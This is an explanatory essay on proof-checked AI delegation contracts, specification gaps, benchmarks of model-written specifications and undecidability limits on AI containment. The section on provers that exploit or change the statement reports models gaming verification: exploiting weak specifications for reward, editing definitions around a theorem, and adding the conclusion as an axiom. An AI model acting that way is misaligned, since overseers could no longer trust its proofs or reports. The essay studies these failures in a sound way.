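A second theorem covers how the standard contract can end. The contract may never start because the initial conditions do not hold. Otherwise it can end in a settlement, which requires the goal to hold when payment begins, or in a termination, which requires an agreed condition such as an approaching deadline. At most one of these outcomes can occur. If a contract with a deadline starts, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by that deadline.

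Both theorems are about the recorded state, and a record can be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add conditions under which compliance in the record means safety in the world. The full set of guarantees depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true | For the purchasing subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | No false claim that an order fits the budget gets through |
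| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that a call can reach | The payment model allows for fees and timeouts |
| Initialization and control | The contract starts in compliance, and the control routine keeps it there | The ledger starts within budget, and waiting does not change that |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof covers, once and in time | Nobody can substitute another seller after the check |
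| Fidelity | The record remains a valid description of the world | Real charges never exceed the amounts in the ledger |
| Adequacy | A compliant record implies the protection that the parties specified | If the ledger is within budget, so is the account |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The subagent has no card number of its own |

None of these assumptions concerns what the subagent wants or how it reasons, which is the strongest point in favor of the approach. The laboratory could replace the purchasing subagent with a different neural network, or let it keep learning from sellers, without redoing any proofs about the Airlock or the tools. The guarantees would hold even if a seller took control of the subagent.

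However, the assumptions still require much evidence about everything else. Coverage and fidelity depend on outside services such as payment providers, which may not behave as modeled. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest packaging each service with its model and supporting proofs in a reusable module, and recording who is responsible for each unproved condition. They prove that modules keep their guarantees when combined, provided that running one module causes no changes that the others' proofs excluded.

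The theorems also do not ensure that any work gets done. A subagent that never finds an acceptable proof will violate no clause, but it will not buy the filters. Ciliberto and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide every statement the Airlock might require, and that a proof may exist but take too long to find. The laboratory might therefore lose an offer even though the order would have been safe.

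They discuss several other risks:

- The contract may not say what the parties mean. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match.
- A seller may write a description that wins a good rating from the expert without offering a good product.
- If the agent runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees, even though every tool call needs a proof.
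- An enforceable agreement may harm outsiders, for instance by making a threat or a cartel more credible.

The scheme is also largely untested in use. Ciliberto and colleagues provide an implementation and Lean proofs, but they defer evaluating whether agents can complete useful work at a reasonable cost. They add that this evaluation must count rejected calls and unfinished tasks, because otherwise a system that refused everything would look like a perfect defense.

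### The purchasing subagent under contract

Ciliberto and colleagues work through a payment ledger that suits the purchasing subagent. When the subagent wants to pay a seller, the payment tool first enters the payment's maximum amount in the ledger, then asks the payment provider to issue an instruction, such as a single-use card with that limit. Each charge is at most the limit the provider issued, which is at most the amount in the ledger, so total charges never exceed the ledger's total. If the ledger's total is b and the budget is B, the subagent can make a payment of up to q only by proving that b + q ≤ B.

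Suppose the budget is 1,000 and the ledger stands at 640. A payment of up to 300 would bring it to 940, so the proof is a line of arithmetic. A payment of up to 400 would bring it to 1,040, which is over budget, so no proof exists. If the provider lets charges run 5 percent over their limit, the tool has to enter 315 for the first payment, which still fits. The tool must enter the amount before the card is issued, because if it waited for a receipt, the subagent could issue several cards in the meantime and overspend. As long as nobody can issue new cards and the provider keeps to its limits, charges that arrive after the contract closes also stay within the budget, because the ledger has already counted them.

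This addresses the fault that the toy machine in Hoare's article revealed, where the variable "spent" stopped matching the money. Fidelity is the requirement that the two always match, and the ledger shows what the payment tool and the provider must do to ensure that.

The subagent therefore cannot overspend, but it can still buy mediocre filters. It could trust the sellers' descriptions, take the first offer that fits the budget and attach a valid proof to each order. The budget clause does not make it choose carefully, which would raise the chance of lasting filters from 0.6 to 0.9. Proof of this kind prevents breaches of the written clauses but not shirking within them. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly claim only that enforcement addresses one part of the principal-agent problem.

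### Paying for a proven goal

Defenders can reply that the contract sets a goal as well as clauses. If the subagent receives nothing until it proves it has done the job, it has a reason to do the job properly. How much this helps depends on the goal.

A careless subagent can meet the goal of having the filters arrive as easily as a careful one, so a better goal is that the filters last a year. The center then pays only for success, as it did in the earlier example without any proof. The Airlock makes that payment reliable because neither side can cheat the other out of it, but the subagent still keeps an average rent of 6. Reliability also matters less inside a merged AI than between a family and a travel agency, since the center has little reason to withhold a reward it has promised to its own subagent. The contract also has to stay open for a year to establish whether the filters lasted.

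Clauses about the work itself do better. The contract could forbid any order until the subagent has opened the test report for every offer, and the tool that fetches reports could record each one. Suppose care costs 3 units, 2 for opening the reports and 1 for weighing what they say, and that opening them without weighing them leaves the chance of success at 0.6. The center can now pay a flat 2 for opening the reports, which it can enforce, and needs a bonus only for weighing them, which is hidden. The bonus w must satisfy 0.3w ≥ 1, so the smallest that works is about 3.33, and a careful subagent's expected bonus is 3. The center pays 5 in all instead of 9, and the rent falls from 6 to 2.

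More generally, if h is the cost of the care that the contract cannot enforce, the rent in this example is 2h. When good filters are worth 40 to the center, the clause raises its expected gain from 27 to 31, compared with 33 if it could prove that the subagent took full care. When they are worth 20, the clause raises the gain from 12 to 13, compared with 15. The clause therefore recovers part of the loss, depending on how much of the work leaves a record.

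A deposit could remove the rest of the rent. Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits as a way to divide losses when a service fails to behave as promised, but the Airlock could also hold one against poor results. In the example without the report clause, the subagent would deposit 6 units of computing time, lose them if the filters failed, and get them back plus another 4 if the filters lasted. This reproduces the fines from the previous section. It works only if the subagent is risk-neutral and already has 6 units to lose, which a newly built one would not.

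The contract could also regulate quality directly, as the travel contract does with hotels. If every filter needs a rating of at least 7, buying one rated 5 becomes a breach. But a subagent that finds a 7 can stop looking, even if there is a 9 further down the list at the same price. The center could close this gap by requiring the subagent to get a rating for every offer on the list and order the highest-rated one that fits the budget. The subagent would then have almost nothing to decide except which offers go on the list. The quality of the filters would depend mainly on the expert, whose ratings the contract treats as true. If the expert is another of the merged AI's programs, the center has to ask whether the expert reads the test reports carefully.

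## The case that proof moves the problem into the specification

A contract that requires the highest-rated filter still allows careless ratings, and critics of verified delegation expect any specification to have a similar gap. Slack, an agent's freedom to serve the principal badly without breaking a rule, then moves to whatever the specification omits.

Let F be the set of behaviors that the specification permits, and let U(b) be the value of behavior b to the center. The proof guarantees that the subagent's behavior is in F, so the center can count only on the lowest value of U(b) in F. A subagent with its own aims will pick whichever behavior in F suits it best. Extra clauses shrink F and can raise the guaranteed minimum, but a clause that is too strict also rules out behavior the center would have welcomed.

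*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification faithful if it accepts exactly what the informal request allows. A verifier may approve an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, or reject a correct one if it is too strong. One of its examples is a program that looks for the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position where the number occurs is too weak, and one that does not allow the answer "not found" is too strong.

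### Sorting a list

Specifying a program that sorts a list of numbers takes more than requiring the output to be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes this program, but not one that turns 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If the output must also contain the same distinct numbers as the input, a program could still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2. The specification must require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with the requirement of order, this leaves one possible output for each list.

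*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same clause in a harder case, where the program sorts only the entries at every third position. The specification requires that the output rearrange the input, that the other entries stay where they were, and that the entries at every third position be in order. Without the second clause, a program that sorted the whole list would pass.

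Even the full sorting specification allows more than one output if the list contains offers instead of numbers. When two sellers charge the same price, either may come first, so a program that always favors one of them still meets the specification. Yang and colleagues also deliberately leave run-time errors and memory use out of their specifications, which describe only how the output relates to the input.

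The precondition can also leave slack. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition accepted none of the inputs the task required, so a program could meet the specification without doing anything useful. Similarly, a purchasing subagent whose promise to choose good filters applied only when they were free could choose bad ones whenever sellers charged, without breaking that promise.

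### Procurement for ten years

A list of numbers has one correct sorted version, but there is no single correct way to run a laboratory's procurement for ten years. The center can still write clauses that are easy to check. The trouble is that each of them permits conduct that the center would not want:

| Clause | Conduct that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Spending never exceeds the annual budget | Buying nothing |
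| No listed item ever runs out | Filling a warehouse with filters in the first year |
| Every order goes to the lowest of three bidders | Inviting a favored seller and two expensive ones |
| Every item passes an inspection on arrival | Buying items that fail a month later |
| No seller supplies more than half of any item | Splitting orders between two companies with the same owner |

The clauses work better together than alone, since a subagent that met one by buying nothing would break another by letting stocks run out. But no number of clauses can cover some parts of the task. Whether a price was good depends on the offers the subagent could have found, and the records contain only those it did find. Evidence about a choice may arrive years later, as when a supplier chosen in the second year goes bankrupt in the eighth. The laboratory will also use instruments that nobody has designed yet,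 so today's list cannot name their parts, and letting the subagent update the list would let it decide what the laboratory needs.

Some clauses would also use words with no agreed boundary. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. A ban on buying from harmful suppliers would have this problem, but a spending limit would not. Young proposes relying on physically enforced limits that hold whatever the software does. Such limits might replace the budget clause, but they could not define good procurement.

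### Enforcing only what is measurable

The center might enforce only the clauses it can write. Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 article, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, that this can be worse than enforcing nothing. In their model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the principal can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, a stronger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

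Suppose the purchasing subagent has 10 hours of computing time a day. It spends p hours bargaining over prices and q hours checking quality. The center gains p × q, because a cheap filter that fails is useless, and so is a good one that costs too much. The center can measure the bargaining but not the checking. The subagent has no preference about how it spends its 10 hours, so without any reward it follows the center's advice and spends 5 on each, and the center gains 25.

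If the center now pays a bonus for every hour of bargaining, the subagent bargains for all 10 hours and the center gains nothing. A strict rule also shifts time away from checking, but does less damage. If the subagent has to prove that it bargained for at least 8 hours, it has 2 left for checking, and the center gains 16. A minimum of m hours reduces the gain to m(10 − m) if m is above 5. A minimum of 5 or less does no harm, but to choose it the center has to know how much the unmeasured work matters. Proof-carrying contracts can have a similar effect even with sensible clauses, because looking for proofs leaves the subagent less time for the filters.

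Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies. The principal can weaken or drop the rewards for measured tasks, or it can assign the tasks it can measure to one agent and the rest to another. In the example, the center could give 5 hours to a bargaining subagent with a strong bonus and 5 to a checking subagent with no bonus. It would again gain 25 if the checking subagent does its work without a reward.

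### Contracts with gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what the parties must do in some situation that may matter. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, because writing more clauses takes effort, and because courts cannot verify some of the facts a clause would depend on. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and that ownership confers this right. A merged AI owns everything its subagents use, so its center always has this right, but it may have delegated the task because it cannot respond in time to use it.

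Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in their 2019 article *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They treat the reward a designer gives an AI as a contract that is incomplete for much the same reasons. In one of their examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract did not mention it, because law and custom supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI researchers should try to build systems that can fill such gaps as people do.

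A proof checker does not use such implied terms. A human purchasing manager would know that ordering a ten-year supply of a chemical that spoils in a month violates the spirit of the job, but the checker accepts the order if the written clauses allow it. To forbid the order, the center has to write the implied term as another clause, which may have its own gaps.

A proof about a program covers every copy of it, but a gap in the specification also affects every copy, so copying makes the gap more harmful. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI shoppers that imperfectly reflect what their owners want. Their mistakes do not distort market prices if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes of a thousand copies of one purchasing subagent would not be independent or average out to zero, because every copy would misuse the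 same gap in the same direction.

### Requiring the subagent to maximize U

The best reply to the critics is that a merged AI has an explicit utility function U that its parents agreed on, so it can require its subagents to maximize expected U instead of listing clauses. That requirement covers late bankruptcies, spoiled chemicals and instruments nobody has designed yet, because all of them affect U.

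This specifies an aim instead of an outcome. An outcome, such as the laboratory always having working filters, depends on sellers and couriers as well as the subagent, while an aim concerns only how the subagent chooses. For each action a, the subagent adds up the value U(a, s) in every possible state of the world s, weighted by the probability P(s), and takes the action with the highest total. A program with this aim is not trying to cheat the center, so the conflict of interest behind moral hazard disappears.

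The requirement does not specify where the probabilities come from. In the earlier hidden-action model, reading the test reports costs 3 and raises the chance of lasting filters from 0.6 to 0.9. If lasting filters are worth 40, a subagent that believes these figures expects a gain of 12 from the reports, so it reads them. Another subagent believes that reading would raise the chance only to 0.65, so it expects a gain of 2, which is less than the cost, and skips them. Both maximize expected U given their beliefs. The second subagent may never discover its mistake, because it never reads a report.

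Without restrictions on beliefs, the requirement excludes very little. By a standard result in decision theory, if there are finitely many actions and states, an action is optimal under some beliefs unless another action, or a random mixture of actions, would do better in every state. A subagent that buys the worst filters on the market therefore meets the requirement if it believes all the others are dangerous. The center could require particular starting beliefs and a rule for updating them, but it would then have to specify what the subagent should believe about sellers it has never dealt with.

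Limited computation creates a second gap. If the laboratory needs 30 kinds of supplies and each is available from 10 sellers, there are 10³⁰ ways to choose the sellers, and shared delivery charges may prevent the subagent from choosing each one separately. The center could ask for the best plan that the subagent has compared, but a subagent that looks at only one plan satisfies this, much as the empty list satisfies "the output is in order". Asking for a plan within a stated distance of the best is better, but the subagent must then prove a limit on how much the best plan could be worth. If it has a plan worth 27 and can prove only that no plan is worth more than 40, it can prove only that its plan is within 13 of the best, even if 27 is the best.

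The specification also has to define what counts as trying. The center might require the program to contain a step that calculates expected U and another that acts on the result. A program could do both and still run the calculation only on a short list of actions that favors one seller. To exclude this, the specification has to cover how the program finds its options, which again requires the details that the appeal to U was supposed to avoid. Hadfield and Koh make the related point that current AI agents are optimizers, but their designers cannot be sure what they optimize.

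The reply does succeed in one case, when the subagent is an exact copy of the center. The center can then compare the two programs symbol by symbol and needs no definition of beliefs, search or trying. The copy has only the flaws the center already has, so delegation adds no new aims. But the copy may still act on different information, and the gaps remain for specialists that need less compute.

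Critics tend to overlook that a merged AI could also use U to look for gaps in the specification. A human employer cannot prove that a contract captures what it wants, because its wants are not written down. A merged AI could try to prove that every behavior in F scores at least some minimum on U, using a formal description of the laboratory and its suppliers. The attempt would expose the gap in the budget clause at once, since buying nothing satisfies the clause but is worth very little. Any proof would depend on how well the description matched reality, but the AI could do part of the search for gaps mathematically.

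### Splitting the task until every part can be checked

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) offer a different reply in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an AI delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the AI keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified by an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

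The center could split the purchase of filters into four parts:

1. Find at least three offers.
2. Fetch the test report for each.
3. Order the cheapest filter whose report shows a pass.
4. Confirm the delivery.

A program could check all four parts. They could all succeed and the laboratory could still get filters for a machine it scrapped last year, because none of them tests whether anyone needs the filters.

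To verify that it has divided a task correctly, the center would have to prove that if every part meets its specification, the whole task meets its own. That proof requires a specification of the whole task. Engineers can write one for a goal such as never overdrawing an account, which is why Chlipala's method of composing proofs works there. But if the center could have written a specification for good procurement, it would have had less reason to split the task.

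The program that does the splitting is therefore an agent with slack. If the center judges it by how many parts pass their checks, the multitask model predicts that it will choose parts that are easy to check and leave out the rest. The center could review each split, but that is monitoring, which the proofs were meant to replace. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for measures that may work well but are not proofs: outside auditors, and a human who specifies values where success is a matter of preference.

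Tomašev and colleagues warn that a long chain of delegation can go wrong even when each part is executed faithfully, because agents that carry out any permitted instruction without reflection will pass small misunderstandings along. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask for confirmation. A subagent that asked whether the old machine was still in use would help the laboratory more than another proof about the order would.

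Splitting the task still helps confine the judgment that nobody can check. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on assigning tasks, the center could give the four steps to verified programs that need little compute and leave the decision about what to buy to a copy of itself. The copy, which needs more compute, would then run only for that decision.

### How well AI models write specifications

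A merged AI would have to write many specifications, so it matters how well current models write them. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used proofs and tests to compare each model's specifications with human-reviewed references. The stricter *CLEVER* (2025) requires a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. According to Yang and colleagues, only 0.621 percent of attempts succeeded at the whole CLEVER task, which also requires a verified program, and one cannot tell from a failure which step went wrong.

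Yang and colleagues therefore ask for an easier proof that the specification accepts particular correct outputs and cannot be shown to accept particular wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoid proofs by converting each specification into a program and running it. Their tests include inputs that programming contestants wrote to break one another's solutions. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) worked with 500 real problems from large software projects and had a panel of AI auditors attack each specification.

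| Source | Model with the best result | Tasks | Faithful specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | OpenAI o3 | 189 | 52% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 164 | 28% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 581 | 78% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, the only model tested | 500 | 56% |

The rates are not comparable because the tasks and standards differ. The 28 percent figure mostly reflects how hard the proofs are, since the same prover could confirm only 30 percent of the specifications that human experts wrote. None of the tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better. However, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that more capable models wrote more specifications that the software accepted, without a proportional gain in faithfulness. Writing the program seems easier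 than specifying it. In Ye and colleagues' test, o3 wrote correct code for 73 percent of the tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues found that models often failed to specify problems they could solve.

Ma and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a good specification helps. Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 85.0 percent of the software problems without help. When it also wrote a specification and verified its repair against it, the rate stayed between 83.8 and 85.6 percent, depending on the verification language. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to 95.1 percent on average. Some of the gain came from the specification showing which code to change, but the model's repair rate was still 6.9 percentage points higher than when it was given only that hint.

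Most of the faults were omissions, as the critics predict. About 42 percent of the model's specifications covered too little of the behavior that the repair required, while only about 4 percent allowed faulty versions of the functions they did cover. These figures are estimates because the auditors were AI models, but the difference is large. In about half of the successful repairs, the program was correct but its specification failed the audit, so the proof gave little reason to think the program was correct.

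Checking specifications against a trusted reference is not a complete solution, because references can be wrong too. Nair and colleagues found a misplaced condition in CLEVER's reference specification for the area of a triangle. The specification constrains the answer only when the base is zero, so a program could return an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3 and still satisfy it.

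AI judges miss errors as well. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, a language model judge missed 26 percent of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mathematical statement that an AI judge considered faithful even though its assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof established nothing. The remedy was to replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions conflict.

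Ordinary verifiers don't warn that a specification is too weak. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a program swaps the case of a letter, but the specification a model wrote for it requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier approved this specification, and also one whose only requirement was "true".

### Provers that exploit or change the statement

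A model rewarded for producing proofs may learn to find weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on programming tasks from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The model received a full reward for a program that passed verification and a small one for a program that only compiled. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

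Tan then looked at what the model was writing. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the program called it. Tan calls this specification hacking. The model had learned to exploit weaknesses that were already in the specifications. It had not edited them, which would have forfeited the reward. The diagnosis rests on five tasks, so it shows that some of the reward came from specification hacking but not how much. On a filtered set of tasks, which had more faithful specifications but were also harder, the average reward never exceeded 0.247.

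Models sometimes change the problem instead of solving it. *QED* (2026), a report on a system for proving open mathematical problems, describes models that strengthened an assumption or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a sudden jump in its model's success rate during training. The existing checks ensured that the theorem stayed the same, but the model could edit the definitions and commands around it. Of 1,024 attempted proofs, 999 passed these checks, but only 286 passed a stricter one that examined the surrounding text. After the developers repaired the reward and resumed training, 499 passed the stricter check.

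Models do not always behave this way. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. It found no systematic gaming when a model translated the problem and proved the answer in a single pass, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

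The results were worse when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages and told the model not to change the translation while proving. GPT-5 added new axioms (statements that a proof may assume) in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of those runs, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages exposed these additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything in the second stage, but it mistranslated some premises in the first, and the comparison could not detect those errors.

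Empty specifications are easy to screen out. *SpecRL* (2026) gives them no reward during training, because an empty specification that passes could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails. But such a screen may catch few faults. In a sample of 115 failures analyzed in *Re:Form* (2025), only 4 specifications were trivial, while 60 were true of the program but incomplete.

The center can also prevent a prover from changing the statement. The system in *FormaTheoria* (2026) records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every existing statement before its proving agents start work. If any hash differs afterward, the system rejects the work and tells the agents to restore the original. With this check, a purchasing subagent could not weaken its own budget clause. But the check also protects a bad specification. If the center locks in "the output is in order", a program that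 returns an empty list will still pass.

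## Whether undecidability blocks verification

Even a good specification is useless if nobody can prove that a program meets it. Some writers on AI argue that no general method for proving this can exist. They rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning the output it returns for each input, or no output if it runs forever. A property of these functions is nontrivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others don't. For any nontrivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. The theorem applies to every language that can express all possible computations, as ordinary programming languages can.

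The budget limit can serve as an example if it is stated as a property of the program's output. Suppose the purchasing program reads a list of offers and returns the total to spend, and a separate program makes the payments. The property is that any total the purchasing program returns is at most the budget. This property is nontrivial because a program that always returns 0 has it and one that always returns more than the budget does not. A program that never returns anything also has it, because it spends nothing. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) lists an upper bound on the output among its examples of properties that the theorem covers.

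The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program T ever stops on an input I. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every T and I. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program, determines whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

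Now suppose that some algorithm could decide the budget property for every program. For any T and I, write this program, which ignores the offers:

```
Q(offers):
    run T on input I
    return budget + 1
```

1. If T stops on I, Q always returns more than the budget, so it lacks the property.
2. If T never stops on I, Q never returns anything, so it has the property.
3. Applying the supposed algorithm to Q would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

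The same argument works for any nontrivial property that the never-returning program has, as long as the last line of Q runs a program that lacks the property. If the never-returning program lacks the property, the argument applies to the property's negation. The argument also works for a subagent that places orders as it runs, since Q can place one oversized order after T stops.

### What the theorem leaves open

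Rice's theorem rules out any single algorithm that decides a nontrivial property of behavior for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the proof for the purchasing loop using Hoare's rules.

It also does not cover properties of a program's text. Anyone can decide whether a program has at most 100 instructions by counting them. But a property can depend on the text and still be undecidable, as Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. An example is having an even number of instructions and never exceeding the budget. An algorithm that decided this could also decide whether any program ever exceeds the budget, after adding a harmless instruction if the program has an odd number.

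The theorem also doesn't cover limits on running time. One can find out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on some input by running it for that long. But a decidable question can still take a long time to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a program that runs a verifier to check whether the program itself will stop within N steps. If the verifier reports that it will not, the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever. A sound verifier can't give that report much before step N, because the program would then stop in time and make the report false. Yet anyone who assumes that the verifier is sound can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop within N steps.

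A designer can also choose a restricted language, such as one where a program must fix the number of passes before each loop begins, so that every program stops. If a program's inputs are also at most L bits long, someone could in principle check all of them. But when inputs can be of any length, the budget property is undecidable even for programs that always stop. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and returns budget + 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but it exceeds the budget for some n exactly when T stops on I, so a general test for the budget property would solve the halting problem.

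### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known use of these ideas in AI safety is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Their proof resembles the one above, except that the constructed program runs T and then harms humans. They assume that running T is itself harmless, because T is isolated from the outside world.

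They apply the theorem to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, by assuming that it must be able to simulate any program on any input. They consider restricting it to programs that people can verify, but reject this. They argue that known methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas an AI that is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general-purpose language and has the state of the world as its input.

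*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the theorem but disputes its application. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers need to predict what a particular program will do. They could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, even one that outperforms people at every task people routinely face. CSER concedes that such a program might still be too complex to predict in practice.

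The AI may not need that restriction. In Alfonseca and colleagues' own proof, T can be any program and does no harm while it is isolated. Likewise, the purchasing subagent could simulate any program and still provably keep to its budget, as long as every payment went through a gatekeeper such as the Airlock. A gatekeeper can't prevent harm to humans in this way unless someone can turn "harm humans" into a test of each action, so the obstacle there is specifying harm.

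Fox objects to the use of Rice's theorem on other grounds. A program might write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, and erase it before returning a harmless answer. Containment therefore depends on how the program computes as well as on what it returns, so Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable. Fox is right, but a direct reduction from the halting problem can often prove such properties undecidable, as it does for orders placed during a run.

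Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the practical difficulty. A busy beaver is a simple machine that, among machines with the same number of states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states, and in 2021 about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder from 1989 was the busy beaver. This instance could be solved even though the general problem is undecidable.

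### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from a similar theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume someone has written a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each of an AI's outputs given the input. No algorithm can then decide, for every AI, whether the judge would approve all of that AI's outputs. They draw the more hopeful conclusion that developers should build guarantees into an AI's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary AI afterward.

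The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests two ways to do this. One is to start with a finite set of proven components and operations and combine them only in ways that preserve the desired property, which produces infinitely many provably aligned systems. The other is to run the judge on every output and replace any output it rejects with a default that it approves. The second method works for any AI that always stops, although the defaults may make it less accurate.

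Melo and colleagues require the AI to stop because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, but an agent that calls it in a loop may not, so they propose a counter that ends the loop. A judge that considers each of the loop's outputs separately can also miss overspending. If the budget is 1,000, ten orders of 200 each pass separately but cost 2,000 together. The judge needs a running total, such as the ledger in a proof-carrying contract.

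They acknowledge that decidability guarantees little. A memory of one megabit has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to check one by one. But they overstate the benefit of a program stopping when they suggest that it makes other properties decidable, because that also requires a finite set of inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite machines that stop does not solve the verification problem. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, but in the worst case this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Deciding whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems is undecidable. If PSPACE-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists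 assume, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast.

The result about all finite systems does not rule out a particular proof that covers infinitely many cases, such as the one for the purchasing loop. These results also don't rule out a verifier that is both sound and fast but gives up completeness. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about general guarantees but accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

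Gumbau Mezquita also considers an AI that modifies itself. He proves that, for certain methods of modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next change will preserve its current safety status. The theorem assumes a method that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. An AI that installed a new version only with a proof that the version kept to the budget would not use such a method, so it could keep modifying itself without losing the guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code as sacrificing some freedom for certainty in this way. Löb's theorem adds a further complication because it limits how far a formal system can be used to establish the soundness of its own proofs.

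### An argument from complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to show that verification fails even for single actions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

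Hasan represents each action by a string x that contains the AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow. He assumes that for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of the strings describe actions that comply with their policy. Since few strings have short descriptions, some compliant actions must have very high complexity.

His theorem is that any sound proof system has a threshold beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies, and K(x) is greater than n". Suppose it could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search through all proofs until it found such a statement for a given n, and print its x. The program contains only the search procedure and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n. For large n this is less than n, so x would have a description shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

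Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify every compliant action above a given complexity. That does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove that x complies, while the theorem concerns proofs that x complies and is also complex. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that x's complexity alone cannot be proved beyond some threshold.

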